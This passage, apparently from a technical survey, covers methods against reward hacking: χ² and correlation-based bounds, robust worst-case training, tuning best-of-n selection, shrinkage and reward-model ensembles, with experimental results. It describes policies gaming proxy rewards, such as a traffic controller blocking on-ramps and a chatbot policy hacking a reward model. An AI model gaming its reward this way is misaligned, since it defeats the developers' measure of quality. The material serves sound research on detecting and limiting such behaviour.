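Here σ is the standard deviation of the residual under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of (W − 1)² under the reference policy, which measures how widely the probability ratio W spreads around 1. If σ is 0.2 and χ² is 4, the mean residual can shift by at most 0.4. If the score is right on average for the reference policy and averages 0.9 for the new one, the new policy's average true reward is at least 0.5.

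This bound needs gold labels only from the reference policy, and it holds whatever feature causes the error. For best-of-n, χ² equals (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which passes 4 between n = 9 and n = 10. With σ = 0.2, the largest possible shift is 0.54 at n = 16 and exceeds 1 from n = 52, which makes the bound uninformative for a score between 0 and 1. Real errors are usually much smaller, because the bound assumes the policy moves exactly towards the responses with the worst residuals.

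χ² reacts more strongly to rare responses than KL divergence does. Over the new policy's responses, KL divergence averages log W and χ² averages W − 1. If training makes a response that appeared once in 100,000 attempts appear once in 100, this adds 0.07 to the KL divergence and about 10 to χ². In the earlier example of heavy-tailed error, a policy gained 7.5 points of score from extreme errors at a KL divergence of only 0.07 nats. Its χ² is about 25,000.

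### A penalty derived from correlation

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan use the same inequality to design a penalty. It relies on r, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. Their definition of reward hacking requires r to be positive.

One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help regulate human traffic. The true reward is higher when total commuting time is lower, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate under ordinary driving, where people hardly ever stop on a ramp. But a policy trained on average speed blocks the on-ramps, so the motorway flows freely while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely, and the correlation breaks down.

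Their theorem rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. For any new policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

The proof uses the proxy minus r times the true reward. Under the base policy this difference has a variance of 1 − r², so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its average can rise by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). Rearranging this bound gives the theorem. A developer can therefore maximise the proxy minus a penalty on √χ², and a stronger correlation justifies a weaker penalty.

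The theorem protects against a loss but doesn't guarantee a gain. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every r below 1 there are problems where the right-hand side is never above zero, even though some policy improves on the base policy in both rewards.

They compared penalties in five settings. For each penalty, they trained five policies and reported the median true reward (higher is better) at the best penalty strength.

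| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | Best KL penalty | Best χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Blood glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 7.07 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended below the base policy. The type of divergence mattered less. For the chatbot, χ² beat KL by only 0.13, while the KL results had a standard deviation of 0.27 across runs. KL did better in the pandemic simulator.

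In the four settings with many steps, it mattered more whether the penalty compared the situations the policies reached or only the actions they chose. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy in its actions but drives patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. A chatbot that writes one response per prompt reaches no later situations, so the two comparisons are equivalent.

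The researchers picked the best penalty strength using the true reward, which a developer could do only with gold labels for the trained policies' outputs. In the chatbot experiment, the "true" reward was a larger reward model, and they did not train on it directly because they found that a policy could hack it too.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy. They train the policy to do well under the worst of these. The worst case has an exact formula, so the policy can maximise it directly:

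r · m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²)

Here m is the average proxy score under the new policy, again with both rewards rescaled. Unlike the earlier theorem, this formula subtracts m² from χ². The correlation already determines how the true reward changes when the policy moves in the direction of the proxy, so only the rest of the movement can cause an undetected loss of true reward.

The example with two features, Y = φ₁ − 0.5φ₂² and S = φ₁ + 0.5φ₂, shows how cautious both guarantees are. S and Y have a correlation of 0.73 under the reference policy, and the table gives the gain in true reward from exact tilting at strength β.

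| β | Actual gain | Guaranteed by *Correlated Proxies* | Guaranteed by Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 1.50 | −10 | −8 |
| 4 | 2.00 | below −10,000 | below −10,000 |

The best guarantee is about 0.31, near β = 0.6, but the true reward keeps rising until β = 4. A developer who stopped at the best guarantee would get little more than a quarter of the possible gain.

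In the same five settings, Liu and colleagues found that their policies had better worst-case rewards than those from the χ² penalty, and similar true rewards. The first result is partly expected, because their method maximises the worst case. They also ran a broader test on the traffic and pandemic simulators, drawing 1,000 reward functions at each of several correlation levels. Their policies had a higher and steadier average reward over a wide range of these levels.

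They also tested a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. The worst-case weights then show which features a policy is most vulnerable to. This version lost its advantage when the true reward depended on features missing from the list, so it has the same weakness as multicalibration with a narrow class.

Both methods need a value for r. Liu and colleagues tried several and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r yet.

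### Why χ² is hard to measure

In simulators, both research teams estimated W with a second network, which learns to tell the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. Liu and colleagues found that the original implementation trained this network too little, so policies still visited situations that the reference policy never reached. Longer training reduced these visits. Liu and colleagues also proved that the estimate's error shrinks at least as fast as the fourth root of the sample size grows, so halving the error could take 16 times as much data.

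A developer can calculate W for any language model response from its token probabilities, but the average of W is hard to estimate. In the two-feature example at β = 2, χ² is 147, but W is only 12 for the median response, and half of the average comes from the 1.3% of responses with the largest W. At β = 4, χ² is 485 million, and half of it comes from about four responses in a million. A sample of 10,000 responses would almost always miss them, so the estimate would be far too low and the penalty too weak.

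Even the simpler KL divergence can be hard to estimate. Coste and colleagues replaced the usual estimate in their PPO experiments because it was noisy and could be negative, which a true KL divergence never is.

### Choosing the strength of selection from gold labels

With best-of-n, a developer can limit the optimisation by choosing n. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this hedging and present an algorithm for it, HedgeTune. The developer collects gold labels for a sample of responses and converts the proxy scores to ranks u between 0 and 1. With Q(u) as the average true reward at rank u, the algorithm then finds the n at which the true reward stops rising:

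∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + n · ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

The factor 1 + n · ln u is negative below the rank e^(−1/n) and positive above it. At n = 16 that rank is 0.94, so a slightly larger n moves weight from the lower 94% of responses to the top 6%. Increasing n helps only if the responses that gain weight are better on average than those that lose it.

The five-bin judge, which is overconfident in its top bin, is a simple example. The table shows the share of best-of-n winners that the expert accepts when ties are broken at random.

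| n | Original judge | Judge with corrected top bin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 64 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Hedging would give n = 4. This avoids the decline but achieves only two fifths of the gain available with the corrected judge, because hedging doesn't change which responses the judge overrates.

HedgeTune also works for softer forms of selection. Soft best-of-n draws n responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λS), where S is the response's score. At λ = 0 the choice doesn't depend on the score, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. At the best λ, the true reward and the score's rank are uncorrelated among the selected responses. Khalaf and colleagues introduce best-of-Poisson, in which the number of draws is random. When the scores are uniformly distributed,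 its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the exact tilt's at the same average score.

They state that, for any bounded true reward, the average true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger, which is too general. If quality rises, falls and rises again with the score, the average under best-of-n can turn twice, and the equation then has more than one solution. A developer can avoid the problem by plotting the whole curve, which takes no additional labels.

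In a synthetic experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and used a reward model's score as the proxy. They set the true reward equal to the proxy, except among the highest-scoring responses, where the true reward fell as the proxy rose. When this reversal covered the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n for n of 50 or more.

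They then trained reward models with 44 million parameters on a larger model's preferences, in some cases with a quarter of the labels flipped, and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased, tuning found the peak. Where optimising a proxy lowered the true reward from the start, the best setting was λ = 0, which leaves the reference policy unchanged. These experiments used up to ten million gold scores, all from a model, so they don't show how well the method works with a few hundred human labels.

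*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* extends the idea to a pool of models and tunes it on a smaller sample. The method applies soft best-of-n to a weighted sum of the models' scores, choosing the weights that maximise the average gold reward on a set of calibration prompts. The test used 200 school mathematics questions for tuning, 1,119 for evaluation and a pool of four small language models. Each model's score for a response was based on the probability it assigned to the text, so the pool contained no trained reward models.

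When Gemma-3-1B wrote the candidate answers, accuracy rose from 43.7% to 62.8% with the tuned pool, compared with 59.4% for the best untuned score. When the strongest model, Phi-3.5-mini, wrote them, accuracy was 84.3% with the tuned pool and 84.5% with the best untuned score. Tuning therefore helped most when a weak model wrote the answers and stronger models could judge them.

### Shrinking scores where evidence is thin

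Hedging applies one limit to every response, but some scores are more reliable than others. The Bayesian correction for random error, often called shrinkage, pulls unreliable scores further towards the average. Suppose again that true quality has mean 0 and variance 1. Option A scores 1.5 with an error variance of 0.25, and option B scores 3.0 with an error variance of 4. Dividing each score by 1 plus its error variance gives an expected quality of 1.2 for A and 0.6 for B.

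Shrinkage reverses the choice. B has the higher score, but it resembles few labelled responses, so the score is weak evidence.

A lower confidence bound has a similar effect without assuming an average quality for responses. The developer subtracts k times the error's standard deviation from each score. That standard deviation is 0.5 for A and 2 for B. At k = 1 both options come to 1.0, and any larger k favours A. If the prior and the variances are right, choosing by the shrunken score gives the best average result, and a further penalty for uncertainty can only lower it. The penalty makes sense when the developer doubts the variances or wants to avoid very bad outcomes.

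### Estimating uncertainty with an ensemble

Both methods need an error variance for each response. A common estimate is the disagreement within an ensemble of reward models trained for the same purpose. In 2023, Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then combined their scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a multiple of the variance between the models.

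In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, the ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model, or about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Neither of the two cautious scores led to over-optimisation, but the average did when labels were wrong. Under PPO, the cautious scores reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty. During training on the average score with clean labels, the variance between the models nearly tripled, which suggests that the policy was moving towards responses that only some of the models overrated.

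Taking the lowest score works only if the models share a scale, and models trained on comparisons do not automatically share one. If one model's scores are all 10 points below the others', the lowest score is always that model's, and the rest of the ensemble has no effect. Calibrating each model on the same gold labels first would prevent this.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models helps when they are independent draws from a training process whose average score for every response equals the true reward. As the number of models n grows, the true reward of the policy tilted on their average approaches that of a policy tilted on a perfect score, and the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. The paper leaves systematic bias, which would break this assumption, to future work.

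The linear reward model from earlier shows how much the assumption of independent errors matters. With a squared fitting error of 0.25, 80% of the measured gain was real. Averaging five models with independent errors would reduce the squared error to 0.05 and make 95% of the gain real. If 0.15 of the 0.25 is common to all the models, averaging five makes only 85% of the gain real, and averaging more cannot raise that above 87%. Models trained on the same labels also share the noise in those labels. Five linear regressions on identical data would be identical, so averaging them would not reduce the error at all.

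*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* derives a similar limit for models that vote on yes-or-no questions. Suppose each model is right 84% of the time and its margin in favour of the right answer is normally distributed. If the margins are independent, five models together are right 99% of the time. If the margins have a correlation of 0.5, five models are right 90% of the time, and adding more models can't raise that above 92%.

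Disagreement between models also can't reveal an error that they all share. All five of Fein and colleagues' reward models favoured a confident tone in wrong answers, so the lowest of their scores would favour it too. In Liu and colleagues' chatbot experiment, an ensemble improved only slightly on the reference policy's true reward.

### What caution costs

If the score is accurate, limiting the optimisation gives up real improvement. With the corrected five-bin judge, a developer who kept n at 4 would have 61% of responses accepted instead of 69% at n = 16. Shrinkage also gives up improvement when it overstates the error. If option B's error variance were 0.25 instead of 4, its expected quality would be 2.4, and choosing A would lose half of that.

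A developer who has to prove an improvement using old data faces a stricter trade-off. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) studies decisions such as assigning treatments, where an analyst tests a new policy by reweighting outcomes collected under the old one. It shows that the policy most likely to pass a significance test makes only a small change to the old policy. Beyond that point, among the best available policies, every increase in the expected gain makes the gain harder to confirm, because a few old outcomes dominate the estimate. Under unusual conditions, collecting more data under the old policy can make the policy with the highest expected gain less likely to pass.

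This trade-off comes from relying on old data. A developer who can label the new policy's own responses avoids it and can optimise in small steps, relaxing the limit after each successful audit.
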